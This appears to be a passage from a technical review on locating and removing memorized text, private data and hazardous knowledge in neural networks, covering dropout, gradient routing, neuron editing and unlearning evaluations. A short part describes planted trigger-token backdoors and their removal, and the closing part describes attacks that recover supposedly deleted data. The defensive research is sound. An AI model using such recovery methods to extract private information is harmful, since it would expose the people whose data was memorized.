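K-FAC is an approximation, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates of the lowest curvatures may be unreliable. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, instead used networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly. They trained one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, and another on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights that lies along its *k* sharpest directions.

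With about 45 directions in the first layer, the network classified ordinary photographs nearly as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the number of directions increased, so no cut-off could separate them.

For wrong labels, the result depended on which images the researchers used to measure curvature. When they used only correctly labelled images, keeping the sharp directions of a late convolutional layer made the network stop predicting many of the wrong labels and classify some of the mislabelled photographs correctly. When the sample included mislabelled images, the separation in that layer was weaker. Across all layers together, the separation failed.

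This makes a method that needs no labels less appealing, because choosing a clean sample requires knowing which labels are right. The problem may be smaller for language models if memorized passages make up only a small part of the text used to measure curvature.

Bernstein and colleagues also tested the averaging argument by measuring how many examples contribute to each direction. If example *i* contributes *c*<sub>i</sub> to the curvature of a direction, the participation ratio is

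Ψ = (Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>)² / (*n* Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>²)

where *n* is the number of examples. Ψ is 1 if all the examples contribute equally and 1/*n* if a single example supplies everything. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, ordinary photographs dominated the sharp directions and noise images the flat ones, as the averaging argument predicts. In the network with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion across the whole spectrum.

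This is probably because a first layer processes a photo of a dog in much the same way whatever its label. The averaging argument therefore explains memorization of strange inputs better than memorization of strange labels, at least in early layers.

To show how deleting directions can nevertheless improve a network, Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model. Each input has *r* useful features and *d* random ones, which act like a barcode that identifies the example. After training on *n* examples with noisy labels, the model uses the barcode to fit some of the noise. Deleting the barcode weights reduces the error on new inputs by

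Δ*R* = σ² *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples and 10 useful features, a barcode of 89 features adds about 10% of the noise variance to the error (89/900), and one of 489 features adds about 98% (489/500).

In a real network, memorization can't be removed as cleanly, because weak but useful features also have low curvature and mix with it. In the linear model, keeping every direction worked best when few labels were wrong, but an intermediate cut-off worked best when many were. This may be why the K-FAC edit improved an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels but worsened the perplexity of a language model, which had much less noise to remove.

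The researchers found a similar benefit in a small transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Trained on only a few rules, it first learned to handle new ones and then overfitted to the training rules. Keeping only the sharp directions in the second block's feed-forward layer restored roughly half of the performance on new rules that the model had lost to overfitting. The same operation on that block's attention layer only hurt performance.

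None of these edits deletes one chosen example and keeps the rest. Bernstein and colleagues tried to do this by computing the Fisher information of a single image and deleting its sharpest directions. When the chosen image was mislabelled, the edited network gave it its true label more often than the wrong label it had memorized. Deleting nine directions for one mislabelled image still let the network reproduce 99.8% of the wrong labels in the group. Deletion was less specific for noise images, where removing nine directions for one image cut accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%.

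For wrong labels, this separation is more specific than any of the neuron searches that Chang and colleagues tested on memorized passages. But the network was much smaller than theirs, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation may look very different in larger models.

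## Training networks to keep memorization in designated neurons

Researchers who look for memorized content in a trained network keep finding it in parts that the network also uses for other memories or general skills. Some researchers therefore choose a set of neurons before training, train the network so that memorization collects in them, and delete them afterwards.

### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues tried this on image classifiers after their greedy search had linked most wrong labels to a few neurons each. Ordinary dropout picks the neurons to switch off at random. Their version, example-tied dropout, makes the choice depend on the image:

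1. In each layer, choose a fixed share of neurons, *p*<sub>gen</sub>, that stay on for every image.
2. Assign each training image its own set from the remaining neurons, amounting to a share *p*<sub>mem</sub> of the layer. The sets overlap, because there are far more images than neurons.
3. Whenever an image comes up in training, switch on the always-active neurons and that image's set, and switch off all the others.
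4. After training, switch off every tied neuron and use only the always-active ones.

They added this step after each layer of a ResNet-9 and trained the network on data with 10% wrong labels. The table gives accuracy with the tied neurons on and then off.

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced | Clean training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
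| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The networks retain almost none of the wrong labels after the removal. The CIFAR-10 network then misclassifies 17.3% of new images. If those errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, it would give any particular wrong label 1.9% of the time without having memorized anything, which is not far below the observed 3.1%. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN.

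The network also lost 9 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Maini and colleagues found that most of the clean images it now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. A network can fit such images only by memorizing them, so most of this loss is expected. But the network is still 8 points more accurate on clean training images than on new ones (the gap was 21 points before), so the always-active neurons probably still hold some memorized detail.

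Making more neurons always active improves accuracy but also lets those neurons memorize more. With 20% of neurons tied to each image, raising *p*<sub>gen</sub>, the always-active share, from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on clean training images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but also increased the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 2.8% to 6.9%.

Limited capacity alone doesn't explain the result. A network with ordinary dropout and a sparse network, each using a similar share of its capacity, still learned more than 99% of the wrong labels. Example-tied dropout always uses the same neurons for a given image, while ordinary dropout uses different ones each time, so the network has to store the label in many places, much as Morcos and colleagues suggested.

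Maini and colleagues switched off all the tied neurons together. They didn't test whether switching off one image's set would delete only that image's label, and the overlap between sets makes that doubtful. *FairDropout* (2025) has since applied the technique to improve accuracy on groups of images that are rare in the training data.

### Memorization Sinks

Language models add a complication, because a text that appears many times is also useful training material. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried a strict separation. They trained a transformer with 344 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model, using 100 of the stories 128 times each and 20,000 others once. In each feed-forward block, the repeated stories could change only a designated group of memorization neurons, and the other stories could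 change only the other neurons.

The separation failed in two ways. Even with all its neurons on, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinarily trained one, partly because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons made the predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training went on. The memorization neurons were active on every story, so the general neurons learned to adjust to their output, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. If a memorization neuron adds 2 to some output on every story, the general neurons learn to subtract 2, and deleting the memorization neuron leaves an error of 2.

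Their second method, MemSinks, applies example-tied dropout to text. In each feed-forward block, 70% of the neurons are shared and learn from every story. The other 30% are sinks, and 30% of those are switched on for each story. Each block has 4,096 neurons, so about 2,870 are shared and 1,230 are sinks, with about 370 sinks on for any one story. The story's ID number alone determines which sinks are on, so they are the same each time the story is repeated. Because any one story's sinks are usually off, the shared neurons have less opportunity to depend on them.

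The shared neurons can also memorize a story, but the method relies on their forgetting it. Suppose one showing of a story strengthens the memory by 1 unit, and each step on another text weakens it by 0.01 in every neuron that takes part. After 100 such steps, the shared neurons, which take part in all of them, have lost the whole gain. The story's sinks take part in only about 30 and have lost 0.3. Ghosal and colleagues proved bounds of this form for a simplified model. They also tracked a single story that the network saw every 40 steps. Under ordinary training, the network kept learning and forgetting the story, while with sinks its loss on the story stayed lower and steadier. A story that the sinks already predict well produces only small gradients, so the shared neurons change little when the network sees it again.

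This account suggests that removing the sinks may not delete all memorized passages. Eichin and colleagues found that other training data constantly damages recited passages but hardly disturbs recollected ones, so shared neurons may keep the recollected passages.

With the sinks removed, the TinyStories model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model, and better than one that never saw the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the level in a model that had not memorized them, so removing the sinks erased most, but not all, of the memorized detail.

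Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million weights on 1 billion tokens and models with 1.7 billion weights on 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, but it also included 5,000 TinyStories documents that the models saw repeatedly. After ordinary training, the loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on unseen ones. In models trained with sinks, removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models then predicted new stories at least about as well as models that had seen each story only once.

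These figures measure loss, and the researchers did not report how much text the models could still reproduce. They left attempts to extract memorized text with adversarial prompts for future work. The models were also trained on only one to three tokens per weight, which is very little for their size.

Another drawback is that removing the sinks reduces accuracy on new text more in smaller models. The method also stops separating memorized content if each text activates too many sinks, such as 70% of them. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that the sinks then have too little protection from interference by other texts.

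Identifying the repeated texts may be the hardest part. In the larger models, each document's ID was a hash, a number computed from its tokens, so exact copies received the same ID. But changing one word changes the hash, so a near-copy would activate different sinks. What the copies have in common could then build up in the shared neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues scrambled the IDs of repeated stories at random, the method tolerated 10% wrong IDs but worked much less well at 50%. Near-copies matter in real training data because models can recite a text after seeing only slightly different versions of it, as Liu and colleagues showed.

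### Routing a topic to chosen weights

The strict separation that failed on repeated stories follows a method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. They wanted to confine whole topics, such as virology, so that a developer could remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A topic is much broader than a memorized example, but their experiments also test whether training can put chosen content in a chosen place.

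Training normally passes gradients backwards through the network, from the loss to every component that contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies them by weights that depend on the training text:

*G*(*v*) = Σ<sub>u</sub> α<sub>vu</sub> *G*(*u*) ∂*u*/∂*v*

Here *G*(*v*) is the gradient that reaches component *v*, and the sum runs over the components *u* that use its output. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection, so training on the text can't change earlier components through it. The network still computes its predictions as usual.

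Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and let the token "California" update only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, the output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the researchers had routed there. They call this effect absorption. Features that a region learns for one topic also reduce the error on related text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

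Absorption is the main advantage of routing over data filtering (removing texts on the topic before training), because a filter has no effect on the texts it misses. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on children's stories, aiming for a model with 28 million weights that knew nothing about forests. They added extra neurons, routed selected tokens of the forest stories to them, deleted them after training, and repaired the damage with a few steps of training on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forests than filtering did. However, it also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best.

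A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, gave less clear results. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they had become at least as important for general prediction. After 32 steps of repair on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was above its original level by 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words hardly changed the virology figure, which supports the claim that more than those words had moved to the chosen neurons. The difference of 0.15 is a modest sign of removal in a model that could barely function without the deleted neurons, though Cloud and colleagues call the results striking.

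### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that the rest of the network learns to work alone. They designate some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer and treat each text according to its label:

| Label | Designated weights while predicting | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Target topic | On | Designated only |
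| Other topics | Off | All others |
| None | On | All |

Turning off the designated weights for some of the ordinary text addresses co-adaptation, because the other weights must predict that text without them. Unlabeled texts go through ordinary training, which matters because a classifier that labels billions of documents will make mistakes.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, aiming to keep what it learned about Spanish in designated weights. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the designated weights, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

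Shilov and colleagues also tested for absorption directly by comparing the size of each group's gradient with the size of its weights, with all masking turned off. Spanish text mostly updated the designated weights and English mostly updated the rest, but the non-designated weights received only slightly stronger updates from English than from Spanish. The size of the gradients therefore can't fully explain why so little leaked, and the researchers suspect that their direction matters as well.

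In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the target. They designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. At any given level of general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

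They then retrained the models on biology to see how quickly it came back:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the target text, left most of the biology recoverable. The masked model needed about two-thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data contained to relearn the subject, much as if it had never learned it. This may be partly because the masked model was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, the later stages of its retraining looked like those of the model with the narrower filter.

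### Larger models

Two studies from 2026 tested the idea on more realistic models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small separate feed-forward module to every layer for each restricted topic. Text on a restricted topic always updates that topic's module and, with a set probability, also updates the shared weights. Ordinary text sometimes runs with a random module switched on, so that the shared weights work with or without it.

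The compute ratio is the fraction of a normal training run that an ordinary model would need to match the tested model's loss. In a test on children's stories, topics whose modules stayed on averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. One removed topic scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 under filtering. A score near zero isn't possible here because a model can predict stories on an unfamiliar topic fairly well from its general English, so the useful comparison is with filtering.

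In models with 800 million weights, Roland and colleagues isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and removing these topics again worked nearly as well as filtering them out of the training data. Removal and filtering held up about equally well when the models were retrained on 512 sequences, though the researchers expect that more data would restore some of the ability after either method. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a topic reduced ability on it by more, while the loss of other abilities stayed small.

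All of these methods require training from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead move knowledge within already trained models of up to 35 billion weights. These are mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, with a router that picks a few for each token. The researchers copy the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does, and weaken the originals. They then continue training so that hazardous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts. Finally, they delete the copies.

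On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, the resulting version of Qwen3.5 answered 32.4% of questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the original model. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, its score rose to 42.8%, while the best competing unlearning method's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. Jin and colleagues also applied a light round of RMU, because deleting the copies left some of the knowledge in the original experts and in weights that the relocation never changed, such as attention.

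### Ordinary networks

Jin and colleagues had to move the hazardous knowledge because ordinary training had not collected it in a few experts. Researchers can impose a location on memorized content, but that doesn't mean one arises by itself. Example-tied dropout confines wrong labels by controlling which neurons each image can use, and ordinary networks have no such rule.

The experiments show that a network can keep much of its memorization in separate neurons without losing general ability. This is hard to reconcile with the view that memorization and general ability must always share the same weights. Recall may still depend on general ability in these networks, since nobody showed that the sink neurons could reproduce a story without the shared neurons.

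Ghosal and colleagues give a theoretical reason why ordinary training would mix memorization with general prediction. Training of the kind they analyse finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that memorizing a text requires changing an output by 1. If one direction in the weights, used by no other text, makes the whole change, it adds 1 to the sum. If four directions that already serve general prediction also respond to the text, each can contribute a quarter of the change, which adds only 4 × (¼)², or ¼. Training therefore uses the shared directions, even though a separate one is available and would be easy to delete.

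The proof covers only a two-layer linear network under several assumptions, including that general features can fit the repeated text exactly. It rules out a completely separate store in that network but doesn't establish how much overlap to expect in a transformer. The result is consistent with one of the paper's experiments on ordinarily trained models, in which using neuron searches to remove memorized strings of random tokens harmed the model much less than using them to remove memorized stories, which resemble everything else it had learned.

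## Removing memorized text and personal data by editing neurons

Designating neurons for memorization only works if the developer does it before training. A developer who discovers that a finished model recites someone's phone number has to search the weights it already has. Most methods for this follow the same procedure:

1. Collect the passages or personal details that the model should forget, usually by prompting it with training text and keeping what it reproduces.
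2. Score the model's components by how much they contribute to that output.
3. Switch off the highest-scoring components or rewrite their weights.
4. Measure whether the model still produces the details, whether it has kept its other memorized text, and how much general ability it has lost.

Studies of personal data often skip the check on other memorized text, although that check is what tests specificity.

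### Privacy neurons

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, looked for "privacy neurons" in BERT after fine-tuning it on Enron staff emails made public during a federal investigation. They wanted the model to forget 20 names, 20 phone numbers and 100 randomly chosen sentences.

Their scoring rule adapts the integrated gradients that Dai and colleagues had used for facts. That method handles answers of one token, but a phone number has several, so the new score adds up the effects on all of them:

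*A*(*i*) = (*h*<sub>i</sub>/*m*) Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> ∂ log *P*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | (*j*/*m*)*h*<sub>i</sub>) / ∂*h*<sub>i</sub>

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> are the tokens of the private text, *h*<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's normal activation, and *j* runs from 1 to *m* = 20, which raises the activation from near zero to normal in 20 steps. To make the model forget several items at once, the researchers picked the highest-scoring neurons for each item and zeroed the ones picked for the most items. For the 20 phone numbers, they zeroed 200 of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

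They measured the risk to a phone number by its exposure:

exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible phone numbers) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank of the true one)

If there are a million possible numbers and the model ranks the true one 1,000th, the exposure is 19.9 − 10.0 = 9.9. Each one-point drop in exposure doubles the rank, so an attacker has to make twice as many guesses.

The edit lowered average exposure from 15.7 to 9.8, which moved a typical number about 60 times further down the ranking. Perplexity on other Enron emails hardly changed. But a copy of BERT that had never trained on the emails had an exposure of only 1.6, so the edited model still ranked the true numbers about 300 times higher than that copy did.

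Wu and colleagues also compared their selection with other ways of choosing neurons:

| Neurons switched off | Exposure | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.07 |
| Random | 12.5 | 3.07 |
| Chosen by Dai and colleagues' method | 10.8 | 3.10 |
| Chosen by DEPN | 9.8 | 3.11 |

Removing random neurons produced more than half of the full reduction. This agrees with the image experiments in which untargeted damage hurt memorized examples most. Only the remaining 2.7 points are evidence that the chosen neurons are specifically linked to the phone numbers.

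The edit's effect also depended on the prompt's wording. In one test, every number in the training data followed the phrase "Contact me at". Exposure fell by 1.8 to 2.8 points when the prompt used that phrase or a close variant, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 when it used "Call me at", "My phone number is" or "You can call me at". A drop of 0.5 means an attacker needs only about 40% more guesses, although Wu and colleagues describe their method as robust to different prompts because exposure fell for all of them.

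The benefit also shrank as the list of phone numbers grew. For 1,000 numbers, the researchers zeroed 2,000 neurons, and exposure fell from 8.3 to 8.0 while perplexity rose from 3.07 to 3.81. They conclude that the method suits small leaks. For names, they report that mean reciprocal rank fell from 1.21 to 1.15, but an average of 1/rank can't exceed 1, so it is unclear what these values mean.

### Learning which neurons to switch off

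DEPN scores each neuron separately and checks the damage afterwards. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, included the damage in the search. They used hard concrete, the mask-training method that Chang and colleagues found most accurate on planted sentences, and alternated between two objectives:

- Σ log *P*(private tokens) + η*R*(*m*), which training minimizes by making the private tokens improbable
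- −Σ log *P*(all tokens) + η*R*(*m*), which training minimizes by keeping the text as a whole probable

The penalty *R*(*m*) grows with the number of neurons that the mask *m* switches off, and η sets the penalty's strength. A neuron should therefore end up switched off only if it matters more for predicting private text than for predicting other text.

The researchers tested two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, on the Enron emails and on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They tagged names, dates, places and laws in the judgments as private. The table gives each model's memorization accuracy, a score for how well it reproduces a text, before and after the researchers switched off the selected neurons.

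| Data and model | Private details | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments, 125M | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| Court judgments, 1.3B | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |
| Enron, 125M | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Enron, 1.3B | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |

Some of the remaining accuracy on private details is probably guessing. On the court judgments, a small model fine-tuned on text without the private details still scored 19.5%. The loss of 3 to 9 points in accuracy on other text is harder to dismiss, although Chen and colleagues describe the model's ability there as preserved. When they varied η, they had to switch off about 3.5% of the neurons to bring recall of private details close to zero, but accuracy on other text had already begun to fall at 2%.

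The selected neurons made up a similar share of every layer except layer 3, which had fewer. In DEPN, about 80% of the privacy neurons were in the top layers of BERT after six epochs of training. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so each could be right about its own model. Both edits reduced leakage, so we can't infer from reduced leakage whether such details are stored in the top layers or in all of them.

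Chen and colleagues also compared the masks they had learned for different categories, and found that masks for two separate sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for dates and for names overlapped less. They call this specificity, but the masks are specific only to a category. If two sets of dates depend on mostly the same neurons, switching off the neurons for one person's date of birth will probably damage the model's memory of many other dates. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) similarly divides neurons by language. It selects neurons with consistently high scores on private text, and separates those shared by all the languages from those specific to one.

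### Masks over individual weights

A neuron has thousands of incoming and outgoing weights, and a memorized passage may depend on only some of them. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains masks over individual weights. The first version, Subnet, finds and deletes the weights that matter most for reciting a set of memorized passages. The second, BalancedSubnet, adds a term to the objective that penalizes selecting weights that also matter for other text.

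They compared 17 methods on small models with planted memories, and then tried the faster unlearning methods on Pythia, using the memorized passages that Chang and colleagues had collected. These are the results for several of them on Pythia-6.9B:

| Method | Passages recited | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 19.5 | |
| Slimming | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 seconds |
| Hard concrete | 13.7% | 27.0 | 1 minute |
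| Greedy search | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Subnet | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 minutes |

The greedy search, adapted from Maini and colleagues' method for images, removed the most recitation but also did the most damage in this table. Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed similar amounts of recitation, but BalancedSubnet's extra term cut the rise in perplexity from 9.9 to 3.3. So the weights that matter most for recitation include many that the model also needs for ordinary text, and a search that accounts for this can avoid some of them.

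This comparison doesn't show whether the deleted weights held those particular passages. Merullo and colleagues' comparison is more encouraging on that point, since BalancedSubnet, trained on web passages, left most historical quotations intact. But this selectivity also means the developer has to know what to delete.

Sakarvadia and colleagues trained some of the small models to repeat one fixed token after a trigger token. In a four-layer language model, BalancedSubnet removed this behaviour completely but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. Every other unlearning method they tested left more than 93% of it intact. A trigger works across many texts, so it is closer to a rule than to a memorized passage, and methods that can delete passages may not be able to delete it.

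In other models, the planted memories were sequences of numbers with small random errors. Further training on ordinary sequences, without first locating the memories, removed all of them and left accuracy unchanged at 97.0%. This took 25 seconds, compared with 6 for BalancedSubnet, a localization method. In the small language model, further training took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet.

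Example-tied dropout, which had worked well for image classifiers, did badly in the same tests. It prevented memorization of the noisy number sequences, but the model's accuracy on ordinary sequences was only 41.6%. In the language model, perplexity was too high to be meaningful.

### Rewriting the feed-forward layers

Switching components off leaves the model to produce whatever it can without them. An editor can instead make the model produce a harmless substitute. Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, did this in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and in two smaller GPT-Neo models. They searched the Pile for email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses, and found the ones that each model reproduced when given the preceding training text. Their method, PME, then works as follows:

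1. Feed the model the 200 tokens that came before the private detail in the training data.
2. Adjust the vector at the last layer until the model would output a placeholder, such as "mail@domain.com". Call the adjusted vector *x*\*.
3. Give each layer a share of the responsibility. Add up the outputs of the feed-forward blocks up to that layer, measure how far the sum points in the direction of the original final vector, and divide by the total over the layers.
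4. Multiply *x*\* by the layer's share to get the output that its feed-forward block should now produce.
5. Change the block's output weights so that it produces this output for the private prompt and roughly its old outputs for everything else.

Step 5 treats the block as a key-value memory. The keys are the neurons' activations and the values are the block's outputs. The change to the output weights has an exact solution, taken from an earlier editing method called MEMIT:

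Δ = (*V*\* − *V*<sub>0</sub>\*) *K*\*<sup>T</sup> (*K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> + *K*\**K*\*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

*K*\* holds the keys for the private prompts, *V*<sub>0</sub>\* holds the current outputs, and *V*\* holds the new ones. *K*<sub>0</sub> holds keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, which represents everything the edit should leave unchanged.

Suppose a block has a single neuron whose activation on the private prompt is 1, and the output has to move by 5. If Wikipedia text activates the neuron heavily, so that *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> is 9, the weight changes by 5/(9 + 1) = 0.5, and the output moves only a tenth of the way. If Wikipedia text hardly activates it and the term is 0.25, the weight changes by 5/1.25 = 4, and the output moves 80% of the way. The formula therefore puts most of the change where it has little effect on ordinary text,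 much as edits along flat directions of the loss do.

The formula will write the placeholder into any layer, in proportion to the share from step 3, whether or not that layer's block stored the address. Because the share comes from a running sum, each layer's share also includes what the layers below it added. Ruzzetti and colleagues do not present the share as a map of where the data is stored. They edit every layer, and they cite the finding by Hase and colleagues that locating a fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit.

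The table shows how many email addresses GPT-J leaked when prompted with 50, 100 or 200 tokens of the original text. Each method made its edits using the 200-token prompts.

| Tokens in prompt | Unedited | PME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 |
| 100 | 476 | 1 | 1 | 386 |
| 200 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

GRACE adds to one layer a component that recognises an edited prompt and substitutes a different output. It doesn't change the model's own weights, so they still store all the addresses. But if evaluated using only the 200-token prompts, GRACE would appear to have removed 99% of them.

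PME remained effective with the shorter prompts. It also stopped the few leaks that occurred when the prompt gave only a person's name, as in "the email address of ... is". After the researchers edited all three kinds of data in GPT-J together, prompting with training text produced 5 leaks, down from 2,655 according to one of the paper's tables or 2,179 according to the others. MEMIT left 20 leaks and changed the model's ordinary continuations more than PME did.

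The edits did little damage to general ability. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests didn't change, and the largest rise in perplexity on the other tests was from 5.96 to 6.48. These tests used ordinary text and standard benchmarks, so they didn't measure whether removing one person's address would leave another person's intact. The method worked less well on web addresses in the smallest model, where 16 of 75 still leaked.

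### Choosing weights by theories of memorization

If theories about where memorization happens are right, an unlearning method should be able to use them to choose which weights to change. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, tested this in image classifiers. They turned each theory into a rule for choosing weights, reset the chosen weights, and retrained them without the images the model was meant to forget.

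One rule chose the layers closest to the output, following the two 2021 papers that linked memorization to late layers. Another used Maini and colleagues' greedy search for critical channels. Two other rules served as comparisons. One chose the layers closest to the input, and the other, an existing unlearning rule called SalLoc, picks the individual weights with the largest gradients on the images to forget.

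The images to be forgotten were a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set, drawn from two of its ten classes. A well-edited model should match the accuracy of a ResNet-18 retrained from scratch without those images, both on the forgotten images and on new ones.

Neither theory gave a good rule for choosing which weights to reset. Resetting the last layers removed too little memorized content unless it covered almost the whole network, which fits the experiments that rewound or retrained single layers. Resetting the first layers removed more but lowered accuracy on new images, probably because it disrupted processing in all later layers. Maini and colleagues' search selected too few weights to be effective with this method, and it performed similarly to SalLoc at the same number of weights.

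But two features of that search were useful. It selects whole channels instead of single weights, and it multiplies each gradient by the weight, so it ignores weights too small to matter. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues built these into a faster rule. Each weight θ<sub>j</sub> gets the score |θ<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>j</sub>|, where *g*<sub>j</sub> is the gradient on the images to forget, and each channel's score is the average of its highest weight scores. When the method reset about 30% of the network's weights, accuracy on the forgotten images was within 0.4 points of the retrained network's, and accuracy on new images was 2.2 points lower. This was better than the results of the other localized methods.

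To test whether the choice of weights mattered, the researchers compared each rule with a random choice of the same number of weights or channels from each layer. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the edited and retrained networks' accuracy on the forgotten images, with a budget of 16% of the weights. A perfect edit would have a gap of 0.

| Rule | Weights chosen by the rule | Random weights, same number per layer |
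|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues' search | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| SalLoc | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| New rule | 2.9 | 8.6 |

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that localized unlearning succeeds because it finds critical parameters, and each rule beat its random counterpart by 5 to 6 points. But the number of channels reset in each layer mattered about as much as which channels were reset. Random channels distributed across layers in the same way as the new rule's did better than the channels the greedy search picked.

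The chosen weights were not very specific to the forgotten images either. When the images to forget were a random sample from all ten classes, the gap was 1.7 points with gradients computed on the whole training set and 0.7 with gradients computed only on the images to forget. Using only the images to forget mattered more when they came from two classes. In both cases, these images were mostly ordinary photographs that a network could often classify without having seen them, so the experiment is better evidence about deleting training data in general than about deleting memorized examples.

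The evidence for language models is similarly mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared methods that locate facts by tracing which components affect the output with one that finds the feed-forward layers where the model first looks the fact up. According to Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, unlearning at the locations found by output tracing was no better than unlearning without localization, and sometimes worse, but unlearning at the lookup layers was better than both. The reasoning behind the lookup method is that an edit that blocks only the later steps leaves the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker may find another way to read it.

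### Checking what is left

Researchers have three main ways of checking whether an edited model still contains the text.

The easiest way to check an edit is to change the prompts, which revealed weaknesses in both GRACE and DEPN. Altered prefixes also drew out passages in Huang and colleagues' tests of other unlearning methods. PME passed its own prompt tests, but Ruzzetti and colleagues mostly used greedy generation and asked once for each detail, leaving attacks with repeated queries to future work. If an edit only moves a phone number from the most likely answer to the second most likely, greedy generation will never reveal it, but an attacker who samples many answers will soon find it.

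*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) tests model editing, which it considers the most promising way to delete sensitive information, against attackers who can make a few guesses and check each one. In some experiments, these attacks recovered "deleted" information in up to 89% of cases. An attacker with the weights can also use the logit lens to look for the answer in earlier layers. It may still be readable there even if the last layers suppress it, as the true sums often were in Du and colleagues' addition model.

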